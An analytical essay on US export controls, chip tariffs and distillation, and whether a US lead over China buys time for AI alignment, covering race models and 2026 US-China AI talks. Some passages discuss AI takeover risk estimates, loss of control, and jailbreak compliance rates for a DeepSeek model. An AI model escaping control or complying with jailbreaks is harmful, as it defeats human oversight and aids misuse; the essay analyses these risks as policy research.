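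Distillation lets developers get around the controls without obtaining more chips. A developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which saves some of the research and computing that went into the stronger model. Anthropic accuses Chinese developers of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made a similar accusation against Moonshot, and suggests that the poor hacking results of its K3 model lend the accusation some support. American companies restrict what their models will do for hackers, so a copier would have less to learn from in that area.

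It is unknown how much distillation helps. scaling01 noticed that Chinese models had been improving faster than American ones on one index since the autumn of 2025, but saw several possible explanations. One is that following is easier than leading, because the leader has already shown what works. Distillation can't take a developer far ahead of the models it copies, so a tariff that delays American models may delay Chinese ones too.

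### Limits on Chinese chipmaking

China can make AI chips, but it can't make enough of them or match the best. The most advanced factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. China has not been able to buy these machines since 2019. Its leading chipmaker, SMIC, uses older machines and prints the finest layers in several passes. This takes longer and ruins more chips, so each machine produces fewer working ones. China also struggles to make high-bandwidth memory in large quantities. Stewart cites research that found China more exposed than the United States to disruptions in the chip supply chain.

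SMIC is nevertheless expanding, and DeepSeek V4 can run on Huawei's chips, according to Fudan University. AI may make it easier to switch to Chinese chips, since much of the difficulty is in rewriting software. Z.ai's agent did most of that work for one model in two weeks. However, better software doesn't increase the number of chips the factories make.

### Whether the controls work

People who think the controls work rely heavily on what Chinese developers say about shortages. DeepSeek's founder has called compute the company's biggest constraint. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who described the effect of supplying American chips as "huge, really huge". Chinese executives might exaggerate shortages in the hope of getting the controls lifted, but doing so would also mean admitting weakness to investors and customers. Anthropic says the people in China who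 call the controls futile seem to be mainly officials and state media, who probably hope to influence American policy.

Critics argue that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. Chinese designs made up more than 41% of the AI chips shipped in China in 2025, according to Fudan University, while China's share of Nvidia's revenue reportedly fell from over 20% to about 5%. When the United States offered China the H200, Trump said China had declined because "they want to develop their own".

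The 41% share is weaker evidence than it looks. If Chinese buyers get 600,000 foreign chips and 200,000 domestic ones, and a ban then cuts the foreign chips to 290,000, the domestic share rises from 25% to 41% even though China makes no more chips. A rising share shows that Chinese chips are replacing imports only if the total does not fall. Beijing was also spending heavily on its chip industry years before the October 2022 controls. Still, the controls made self-sufficiency more urgent, and buyers who might have preferred Nvidia now give Huawei the sales and experience it needs to improve.

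The other criticism is that Chinese developers learn to use compute more efficiently when it is scarce. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of the seven tests where prices were compared. But efficiency gives China a lasting advantage only if American companies can't copy the methods behind it. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods, and a company with ten times the compute can use them too. Scarcity also leaves Chinese developers less compute for testing new methods, as Anthropic points out.

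Four years of controls have not produced a steadily growing American lead in models, and by some measures the lead is narrower in 2026 than in 2025. Supporters can argue that China would have caught up without the controls, and that smuggling, rented chips and distillation explain why the lead has not grown steadily. Critics can argue that a policy with so many leaks was never going to work. The measured gap cannot show who is right, because nobody can observe what Chinese developers would have built with free access to American chips. Their chip shortages make it likely that the controls have slowed them somewhat, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

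Anthropic thinks that closing the loopholes could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is ambitious if compute is the only difference. With G at 24, a 12-month lead requires 24 times China's compute, and a 24-month lead requires 576 times. If only algorithms were improving, ratios of 6 and 36 would be enough. The forecast is easier to believe if American companies also keep their methods secret, stop distillation, and use their better models to speed up their own research, none of which the formula includes.

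### How long controls take to matter

A control imposed today does not affect the chips China already has. In an online debate in 2025, one writer argued that this makes policy on chip production nearly irrelevant. If AI takes off within a few years, the writer reasoned, the factories and power stations that matter already exist or are under construction. If AI develops slowly, chips will end up with whoever can earn the most from them, and the countries that use AI best will gain more than those that make the chips. On this view, a ban works like a large tax that smugglers will pay as long as the profits are high enough.

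A researcher who had studied Chinese chipmaking replied that the writer was treating very different controls as one. A company needs perhaps 6 to 12 months to buy and install chips, and another 6 to 18 to develop a model with them. Controls on AI chips therefore start to affect new models after one or two years, and they affect how many customers a company can serve even earlier. Controls on chipmaking machines take longer because they first have to reduce factory output. Controls introduced in 2025 could affect Chinese models from about 2027 if they covered chips, and from about 2030 if they covered the machines. Controls on memory and chip design software would probably take effect between those dates.

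The writer accepted these estimates but pointed out that 2030 is too late for anyone who expects the decisive developments before then. The writer conceded more about access to chips. The original argument had assumed that Chinese companies could easily rent the chips they could not buy, but the researcher persuaded the writer that renting was harder than that and that the restrictions kept those companies from getting large amounts of compute. The writer added a note to the post saying that export controls on chips would probably matter, while still doubting that policy on where chips are made would.

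The researcher estimates that a ban on selling chips in November 2026 would mostly affect Chinese models released in 2028. The rule on rented data centres could work faster, because it also applies to chips that are already running. Data centres that serve Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence, and if one cuts off its customers, they lose compute they are using now. A tariff also takes time to work, since it affects only new purchases. If the takeoff period begins within two years, new limits on chipmaking machines will come too late to change who is ahead when it starts, although limits imposed years ago are still holding back Chinese factories.

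### Tariffs on the countries that enforce the controls

The US depends on other countries to help enforce its export controls. American officials can refuse a licence, but once chips are in Malaysia, stopping someone from sending them on to China is mostly up to Malaysian customs officers and police. In a mid-2025 article for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Joseph Webster and Jessie Yin warned that tariffs could make such countries less willing to help. A government that loses access to the American market has more reason to seek Chinese trade and investment, and so to avoid annoying Beijing by enforcing American rules.

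The timing of events in April 2025 gave Webster and Yin some grounds for concern. Soon after Trump announced his worldwide tariffs, Xi Jinping visited Vietnam, Malaysia and Cambodia and presented China as a defender of open trade. The agreements that followed included a call for more cooperation with Malaysia on AI. That month, Taiwan shipped $307 million of AI chips and other computer hardware to Malaysia, more than half the total for 2024. They acknowledged that the shipments did not prove smuggling, because Malaysia is also a popular place to build data centres.

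They describe a risk, but no one has measured the effect. But Malaysia tightened its controls that July, when it began to require permits for exports of American AI chips while negotiating its own tariff rate. Washington can also use a tariff as a bargaining tool by offering to lower it in return for better enforcement. This works only if the other government believes the tariff will fall. Such an offer is less convincing when tariffs return under a new law each time the old one lapses, as the country tariffs did in 2026.

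Even a modest loss of cooperation could shorten the US lead as much as the tariff does directly. In the calculation above, a 25% tariff on chips shortens the lead by a little over two weeks. If weaker enforcement let Chinese developers increase their compute by 20%, that would shorten it by another three weeks. A tariff can also add to the supply of chips available for smuggling or rent, because some of the servers that American buyers no longer want will go to data centres in Southeast Asia.

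## Whether a US lead gives more time for alignment

Export controls may add months to the US lead, and a tariff may take weeks off it, but these changes affect safety only if someone would use the time to make AI safer. People who want the United States to stay ahead for safety reasons expect American developers and officials to use the time this way. With a large enough lead, a developer can pause to test and fix its models before anyone overtakes it, and a government can regulate its companies and bargain with its rivals.

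### The case for a lead

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this argument in an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025. If the United States and China are level at every stage, he said, it makes sense for both to keep pushing, because AI has so much economic and military value. Each also has to worry that the other will build something unsafe or use AI to dominate it. Amodei agreed with a common argument against American safety laws, that China will jump ahead if US companies slow down. He therefore wanted the United States to build a lead. If it were two years ahead, he argued, it could spend six months making its systems safe and still be in front.

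Amodei wanted to gain this lead mainly through export controls. Slowing a rival lets a country keep its own schedule, whereas pulling ahead by going faster leaves it less time to be careful. He admitted that the plan might be futile.

Anthropic's May 2026 paper on competition with China describes two scenarios for 2028. In the one Anthropic hopes for, Washington has closed the loopholes in its export controls and stopped distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and democracies use that time to set rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap Chinese AI is spreading through poorer countries, and China's military hackers are a serious threat. Anthropic expects such a close race to push companies on both sides to release models with fewer checks and to make governments afraid to regulate.

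Anthropic also argues that Chinese developers are less careful. Only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. CAISI found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about people misusing Chinese models. They are weaker evidence of whether a Chinese company could keep control of a far more capable AI, since getting a model to refuse bad requests is a different problem from keeping it under control.

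A lead of a few months gave defenders a head start on attackers when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. Selected partners had the model about two months before the public got one of similar ability, and the makers of the Firefox browser used this early access to fix more security bugs in a month than in the whole of 2025. If a rival had released an equally capable model in March, hackers might have found those bugs first. This head start improved safety, but it is different from extra time to solve alignment. Anthropic delayed only the public release, and its own staff went on using the model.

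### What safety costs

In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander argues that the safety rules under discussion cost too little to threaten the US lead. The main American bills of 2025 asked the largest companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could. Alexander estimated that the tests would cost each company about $25 million, a thousandth of the price of a $25 billion training run. People at AI labs told him that 1% was more realistic after including staff, complexity and delay. He added another 1% for rules he expected later, such as requirements for outside audits and chips that report their location. With the total at 2%, an American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could instead train one 9.8 times as large.

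The price of the training run was a guess, but $25 million is also only 0.25% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage in compute gives a lead of one to two years. If the lead is proportional to the logarithm of that advantage, as in the formula used earlier, a drop from 10 to 9.8 would shorten it by three to six days. He also cites a projection that letting Nvidia sell better chips to China would cut the American advantage to about twofold, which by the same calculation would shorten the lead by 8 to 17 months. Politicians who oppose safety rules for fear of China should therefore worry far more about chip sales.

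Alexander, though, was estimating the cost of tests and paperwork, while Amodei was talking about six months of work. The value of a lead depends on what alignment turns out to need. If testing and disclosure are enough, almost any US lead is long enough. If alignment takes a six-month halt, a three-month lead is too short, but a 12-month lead is long enough. If it takes ten years, no lead that anyone has proposed is long enough.

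Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, considers a similar range. A leading company acting alone might have two to nine months to spend on safety, and a determined US government might have one to three years. A strong international agreement might allow ten years. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% with the agreement and 75% if hardly anyone makes an effort to prevent it. These are one researcher's judgements, and his cases differ in political will as well as time. But they suggest a lead is most useful for work that takes too long to fit into ordinary development but can be finished before the follower catches up.

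### One company's lead and the country's lead

Several competing labs build frontier AI in the United States. Suppose the country is 12 months ahead of China, but its best lab is only two months ahead of the next American one. If the best lab stops alone, a domestic rival will catch up in two months, whereas if a federal rule makes every American lab stop, they have 12 months before a Chinese lab catches up.

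| Who stops work on stronger models | Time before a rival catches up, with China 12 months behind | With China 3 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| The leading US lab alone | 2 months | 2 months |
| All US labs, under a federal rule | 12 months | 3 months |
| All US labs, but China steals the best model on the first day | none | none |

A wider US lead over China gives no extra time to a lab that stops development while its US rivals continue. Export controls widen that lead but don't change the gaps between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and these companies often overtake one another within weeks.

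A cautious government would not use the whole national lead. Amodei's example uses a quarter of it. At that rate, a 12-month lead gives three months for safety work, and the present lead of roughly two to eight months gives two weeks to two months.

Amodei distinguishes a lead among Western companies from a US lead over China. He told ChinaTalk that Western companies can coordinate because a legislature can bind them all with one law, but that no comparable authority exists over the United States and China. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulation.

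Amodei proposed such a law in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. Outside testers would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model's release. This would help prevent a careless American company from undercutting a careful one with the products it sells. But unless the law also covered internal use, a company could still use a blocked model to build the next one. Amodei writes that stricter measures may become necessary, perhaps soon.

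### Whether the leader would stop

In his 2024 argument for racing, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of the margin to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes an American government that cares about alignment, and that the Trump administration has shown little sign of caring while promising global dominance. A later government might care more, but a lead gives more time for alignment only if whoever holds it at the critical moment wants to use it that way.

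Even a worried leader also has a reason to keep its lead, because the more it fears what a rival would do with advanced AI, the more it loses by letting that rival get closer. In Anthropic's hopeful scenario for 2028, American models are far ahead "and the lead is growing". The scenario mentions breathing room for setting rules, but no pause. If the lead is growing, the US can't be slowing down much, unless China is slowing down even more.

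The models differ on how much a lead reduces the pressure to hurry. In Armstrong's model, the leader becomes more careful as its lead grows, because extra risks would gain it nothing. In Gan's model, a lab with a year's lead over two rivals that are level with each other still wins the prize only 55% of the time, so it has plenty of reason to hurry. The 2026 experiment with paid players found only weak signs that the player in front behaved differently, so it doesn't settle the question.

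Anthropic's conduct is the closest thing to a real test. City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI* noted in February 2026 that the company's promises to pause no longer apply if it thinks it isn't ahead of its competitors. One trigger for those promises is a dramatic acceleration of AI progress, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines as a doubling of the usual rate that plausibly comes largely from automated research and seems likely to lead to more. If Cotra is right that Anthropic already progresses at least twice as fast as it used to, mostly because of AI, the company may be at or near that threshold. But its lead probably doesn't oblige it to pause, because OpenAI and Google are too close. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says many outsiders now expect Anthropic to put some effort into safety without letting it disrupt the business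 much, and some concluded that no lab's safety commitments are worth anything.

*Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft research notes, gives a more detailed plan for using a lead. The plan assumes a responsible company that is 1 to 12 months ahead and willing to make large sacrifices for safety. The company keeps improving its AI systems until they could do alignment research without people. It then stops making them generally more capable and uses most of its lead to check that they are trustworthy before handing the research over to them. It saves some of the lead because the AI systems will also need time to work safely.

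The plan puts the pause late because more capable systems can do more of the safety work and researchers learn more from studying them. Its drafters still write that a takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely result, and they expect real companies to do worse by racing past the point where they should have stopped. The drafters want companies to use their leads for safety, so their pessimism is worth taking seriously.

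### Theft and copying

A lead gives the leader time only if followers have to catch up through their own work. Anthropic says that Chinese developers have stayed close by smuggling and renting chips and by distilling American models, and its hopeful scenario depends on stopping all of this. Distillation may be the easiest of these to stop during a pause, because developers can distil a model only if they can query it. If a company keeps a new system private while testing it, outsiders cannot distil that system.

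Theft is harder to prevent. *The Manhattan Trap* points out that even the Manhattan Project leaked important secrets to the Soviet Union. A company that pauses with a dangerous model on its servers gives spies several extra months to steal it. Tighter security also has drawbacks. Surveillance and isolated computers may drive away talented researchers, and putting the whole project in one place makes it easier to bomb. Still, even in the worst case, shown in the bottom row of the table, China would have the stolen model but far fewer chips to run it or build a successor. Alexander notes that some safety rules also protect the lead, such as California's law requiring large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft.

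The alignment roadmap says that if Chinese progress comes mostly from American models and methods leaked through bad security, a slowdown in the United States would slow China too, and an early slowdown would barely reduce the US lead. It suggests that American companies might then advance only as fast as China could on its own. If China does rely on leaks, speeding up in the United States would mostly speed up both countries, although people who complain that China copies everything usually conclude that the United States must go faster.

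### Jeffrey Ding's objections

Two weeks after Anthropic published its scenarios, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He compared the company's confidence to religious dogma and questioned seven of its assumptions, starting with when advanced AI will arrive. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything in 2026 or 2027, but Anthropic's paper gave 2028. Ding has heard since 2017 that such AI is two years away. If it takes another decade to affect national power, a lead in 2028 matters much less. A drawback of the chip controls also becomes more serious, because they give China time and reason to build a chip industry that future controls can't affect.

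Ding's research on earlier technologies supports a slow timetable. Electricity took decades to change armies, and did so mainly through communications, transport and supply. He also doubts that China would use AI better than the United States if their models were nearly equal, as in Anthropic's gloomier scenario. Chinese businesses, for example, use cloud computing at about half the American rate.

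One reader objected that Ding hardly considered the possibility of AI improving itself. That objection is stronger now that AI does a substantial part of the leading companies' research. A forecast that slips by a year or two is also poor evidence that the event is ten years away. Ding's history fits some uses of AI better than others. An army may need decades to reorganise around drones, but the Firefox team was using Mythos within weeks, and hackers with the same model could have been just as quick. His evidence is therefore more reassuring about China's factories and armed forces than about cyberattacks or AI research.

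Ding is also unconvinced that a large American lead makes AI safer, and he quotes Armstrong and colleagues' finding that extra teams can sometimes lower the risk. That finding doesn't really support him, because it concerns the number of teams racing when each knows only its own capability, while he is arguing about the size of a lead. In the same model, when capabilities are public, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful. Ding could have made better use of the model by pointing out that an American lab's nearest rival is usually another American lab.

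### How China might respond

Ding's best point about safety is that tighter chip controls make it harder for the US and China to cooperate. An agreement to limit AI might rely on chips that can report how their owners use them, and China would have to trust that American chips contain nothing beyond that reporting function. Chinese fears of backdoors have already weakened this trust, and tighter controls make it harder to build. Ding grants that the controls may still be justified, but wants Anthropic to acknowledge this drawback.

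Trying to keep China behind could also make China try harder and help start the self-fulfilling race that Rendall and colleagues fear. Alexander considers a narrower version of this worry, that making its own chips may be about China's fifth national priority and an alarming American lead could move it to first. He thinks keeping the lead small now to make it bigger later is too clever. He adds that anyone who accepts this reasoning can't also oppose safety rules because they would shrink the lead.

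Alexander's reply shows that some of his opponents are inconsistent, but it doesn't show that China would stay calm. He is probably right that American restraint would change little about China's work on chips, since China was already trying hard before the controls began. But China could much more easily put the compute it already has into one national AGI project. That would take only an order from Beijing, so the government's view of American intentions might matter a good deal.

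Anthropic thinks that safety talks go best when the United States has a large advantage. Amodei was less hopeful in 2025. He understood that Chinese officials had shown little interest in American approaches, and guessed that treaties might make things 10% safer. A US lead could help Washington get a deal it wants, because China would have more to gain from a limit that stops the US from pulling away, though it might refuse one that leaves it permanently second. But a lead would also give Washington less reason to offer a limit.

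### The trap in wanting to win

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept, for the sake of argument, two beliefs held by people who favour a race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. They then work out what else follows from those beliefs.

A leap in AI capability would give a country a decisive advantage only if it were very fast. If it were gradual, rivals would see it coming and either keep up or interfere. But a fast leap is also the worst case for alignment, because methods that controlled the last system may fail on a much stronger one, and researchers would have little time to invent new ones. An AI that could overwhelm a great power's military could also overwhelm the country that built it. A government that believes in a decisive advantage therefore most needs extra time for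 alignment, but it is also the most afraid of losing the race by taking that time.

Katzke and Futerman also describe a dilemma about secrecy. If a rival's spies can steal the work, the lead disappears, but if they can't, the rival may attack before the project succeeds. The rival has less reason to attack if it thinks it can still win, but that requires a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. A wide lead thus gives more time for alignment but raises the risk of war.

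The dilemma leaves out moderate leads. Spies might shorten a 12-month lead to six months, and a rival might not find six months frightening enough to start a war. China has also lived with an American lead for years without attacking, probably because it doesn't regard the lead as decisive. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a country can seek a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence, and Anthropic's paper similarly describes a continuing contest with no finish line. But Chinese generals would have good reason to panic if they believed Amodei, who has compared a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen.

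They conclude that two informed governments would both prefer to hold back if each could trust the other to do the same. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each country, racing alone 2, mutual racing 1, and holding back alone 0. With those numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is more than one in nine. The threshold is low because they rate racing alone as barely better than mutual racing. Someone who thinks the winner would keep control and also get most of the benefits of restraint would set the threshold much higher, or would race regardless.

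### Who would control aligned AI

A US lead could make AI more likely to be aligned, or it could put aligned AI into better hands. The second benefit doesn't depend on anyone pausing, though people often treat the two as one. If alignment turns out to be easy, it matters enormously whether the leader is a democracy, and hardly at all how careful it was. Anthropic points out that dictators have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and that AI could replace them. If alignment fails, it matters little which country the company that built the AI is from.

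*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how someone can reasonably accept a large risk of catastrophe to influence who wins. Suppose the United States expects a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States holds back. If the United States considers a Chinese victory as bad as losing control, it prefers to build. If it considers a Chinese victory half as bad, the two risks are equally bad and it has no reason to prefer either choice. If it considers a Chinese victory a quarter as bad, it should hold back. Two people who agree on all the probabilities can therefore still disagree about the race because they differ on how bad a Chinese victory would be.

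American control of AI might not be democratic. Katzke and Futerman argue that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over other Americans, which would make a coup far more likely to succeed. A project built quickly and in secret would also escape the public scrutiny that might prevent a coup. Rendall and colleagues also warn of dictatorship at home. Ding thinks that China could keep pace in AI without spreading authoritarian rule, just as the internet spread without making China or Russia democratic.

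Amodei largely accepts the warning. He writes that neither governments nor companies can safely be trusted with full control of such AI, and that each needs checks on its power. He wants autonomous weapons to be subject to courts and legislatures, a ban on using fully autonomous ones inside the country, and more outside accountability for AI companies. A lead might give legislators time to pass such laws, but as with alignment, the extra time would help only if they chose to use it.

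The two benefits conflict somewhat. Pausing would be easiest if one company or agency ran the whole American effort, because no domestic rival could overtake it, but that arrangement would also give a few people the most power. A law that binds several competing companies avoids much of this problem, which is a good reason to prefer Amodei's approach over a national project.

### A lead or extra years

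In the LessWrong dispute of May 2025, Thane Ruthenis preferred having about three more years before AGI to the chance that American companies would be more careful. StanislavKrym, commenting on the same post by Zvi, warned that if the US lost its lead, the government might discover that its AI is misaligned while it is short of chips and electricity. It could then feel forced to use that AI in the economy anyway to keep China from overtaking it. A comfortable lead would make it easier to admit that the AI is dangerous and switch it off.

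Whether a month of lead helps alignment as much as a month of delay depends mainly on how the leader behaves. Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead and there is a one in four chance that it would spend a quarter of its lead on safety. On average, the lead then provides about three weeks of safety work. If a policy could really trade that lead for three years of delay, Ruthenis would be right to accept it for the sake of alignment, though someone who cares mostly about which country controls aligned AI might still refuse.

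A chip tariff involves a much smaller trade-off. On the earlier assumptions, a 25% tariff delays American AI by up to 1.3 months and shortens the lead by about as much. If there is again a one-in-four chance that a quarter of the lead is used for safety work, losing 1.3 months of lead removes an average of two or three days of that work. The delay is much longer than that, but each month of it is less useful than a month's pause late in development, when researchers have the most dangerous systems to study and full use of their chips. A tariff's delay mostly comes earlier and leaves them with fewer chips. The lost lead and the added delay therefore probably both have small effects on alignment. The tariff's effect on which country reaches advanced AI first could matter more, particularly if the true lead is nearer two months than eight.

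Ruthenis gave more weight to another argument for American strength, that control of the chip supply would make a later ban on dangerous research easier to enforce. That advantage doesn't require a leading company to stop voluntarily, and it depends more on who makes the chips than on whose model is a few months better. Export controls use the same power over supply, though they also push China to escape it. A US tariff on chips leaves most of that power in place, because Washington can still decide who may buy them.

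## One-sided restraint and joint limits

Suppose two American developers are on course to reach a dangerous capability in 12 and 14 months, and a Chinese developer in 20. If only the leader stops for six months, the capability still arrives in month 14, but if all three stop, it arrives in month 18. A US chip tariff slows both American companies, so on the earlier assumptions a 25% tariff would move the first arrival to month 13.3. Even a tariff that stopped American development altogether could delay the capability only until month 20.

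A company that stops alone also gives up a better chance at the prize, and in Gan's model one lab's restraint achieves much less than a joint limit. Two papers from 2026 analyze when competitors would accept such a limit voluntarily.

### Two firms and a safety threshold

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to a maximum speed. A safety threshold, representing progress in alignment research or in public institutions, rises at a fixed rate below that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm's AI is below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster could happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm earns more when its own AI improves and less when its rival's does.

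The danger depends only on the more capable of the two firms. If they are equally capable and one slows down, the other keeps advancing, so the firm that slowed loses profit without making anyone safer.

In an invented example, a firm at full speed adds 20 percentage points a year to its own profit growth and takes 10 points off its rival's. Safety advances at half of full speed, and the annual chance of disaster is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year, and if both keep pace with safety, by 5%. Racing therefore gives each firm five extra points of growth, so both do better by keeping pace if the annual chance of disaster from racing is above 5%.

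The danger must be greater for a firm to slow down while its rival races. A leader that drops to half speed loses 10 points of growth and avoids the danger only until the rival overtakes it. Slowing down is worthwhile, at least briefly, if the annual chance of disaster is above 10%.

| Annual chance of disaster when AI is ahead of safety | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Both firms race |
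| 5% to 10% | Both race, or both keep pace with safety |
| Above 10% | Both keep pace with safety |

In the middle range, each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows down if it expects its rival to do the same after catching up. If it expects the rival to keep racing, it races too, because slowing down would cost it about 1.5% of its expected profits and give only a short period of safety. The firms can hold each other to the slower pace by threatening to race forever if the other speeds up. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that races.

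Joint limits also have to begin in time. Suppose the annual danger is 6% and the firms discount future profits at 15% a year. If the firms are level and have already passed the safety threshold, they will pause only if safety can catch up within about 11 months. Otherwise they keep racing, because their profits stop growing during a pause while the systems they already have remain dangerous. Faster safety research makes agreement easier because the firms give up less growth by waiting. If safety advanced at 80% of full speed, the two dividing lines in the table would fall to 2% and 4%.

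These results are less encouraging for an industry growing as fast as AI. If speed had five times as much effect on profits, the dividing lines would be 25% and 50% a year, and companies would keep racing despite dangers that hardly anyone else would accept. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that restraint would be easier if firms also counted the harm to society. The model also assumes both firms know where the safety threshold is. Real developers' estimates of the danger differ by a factor of ten or more, so one company might see a reason to slow down when its rival does not.

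### Hidden progress

Companies use their best models internally before they release them. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos more than three months before the public got a model of similar ability. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model by assuming that each firm sees its rival's progress only after a delay. A firm that breaks the agreement can then race for that whole delay before its rival responds, and it keeps the lead it gained.

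With the 6% danger used above, an agreement holds if the delay is no more than about two years. At 5.5% the limit is about one year, and just above 5% almost any delay makes the agreement fail. Above 10%, it can hold however long the delay is. If growth, danger and impatience were all five times as great, the two-year limit would fall to about five months, which is not much longer than Anthropic's delay with Mythos.

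Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could gain from committing to reveal their internal progress. An evaluator such as METR could work inside each company and report on its unreleased models. A company would then have less to gain by cheating, because its rivals would find out sooner.

### When a pause serves a state's interests

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that each choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing. A state that races goes faster, but if it wins, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that hits both. In this example, winning safely is worth 1 and the loser gets nothing.

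If two equally capable states both pause, each has a 50% chance of eventually winning safely, which is worth 0.5 if a safe win is worth 1. If one races while the other pauses, its chance of winning rises to 82%, but the risk of catastrophe makes racing worth about 0.69 minus 0.12 times the harm of a catastrophe. A state whose rival pauses therefore prefers to pause too if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. If its rival races, it prefers to pause only if a catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad. Between those two values, the states might both pause or both race, depending on whether they trust each other.

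The formulas in the paper also show what happens when one state is ahead:

| Leader's chance of winning if both states make the same choice | Cost of a catastrophe at which a joint pause becomes stable | Cost at which it becomes the only stable outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 95% | 3.9 | 3.9 |

A large lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the follower less willing. In the bottom row, the leader would pause whatever the follower did, because it expects to win. But the follower can raise its chance of winning from 5% to 18% by racing while the leader pauses, and it will unless it considers a catastrophe at least 3.9 times as bad as winning is good. This is a concern for people who want a wide US lead so that Washington can negotiate from strength, because with a wider lead China would have to fear a catastrophe more before it agreed to stop.

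Sharing the benefits makes a pause easier to reach. If the loser could expect 30% of the prize, a pause would require two equal states to consider a catastrophe only 0.8 times as bad as winning is good. Without that share, the figure is 1.6, and it would rise to 2.9 if the assumed risk were 5% rather than 15%.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control is growing, which would bring a pause closer. They cite the more than 30,000 people who signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause, a poll in which 64% of Americans wanted superintelligence to wait until it was demonstrably safe, and the 28 countries that signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in Britain. But their model depends on what governments believe, and one of their examples of government action, President Biden's AI safety order, is no longer in force. Two of the researchers also work at the Future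 of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence.

In the model, states choose only once and cannot cheat on an agreement, so it can help show whether a state would want a pause, but not whether a pause would last.

### The attempts of 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, and 1,386 of them had signed it by mid-September. According to Fudenberg and Koh, it asked Washington to back international work on the tools that a slowdown at the frontier would require. The statement did not bind the signatories' employers. In September, Dario Amodei called for slowing development itself so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon expressed support.

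The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI that month, during trade talks in the United States, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington a few days later, he and Trump agreed to continue the dialogue and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents.

The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). But in announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), Washington calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls them the "AI Dialogue". The White House promised another session by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence"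 dialogue amid AI tensions*.

玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggested three topics for the November US-China AI dialogue in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents each side must report and how quickly, and how to give other countries a voice. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A limit on speed was not among the expected topics, but a joint limit would need some of the same groundwork, because the two governments would have to define a danger the same way before they could agree to stop at it.

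It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Trump and Xi met separately from the dialogue in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Five days after the meeting, a photo caption in Abiri's Caixin article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the dialogue as scheduled for November. The leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

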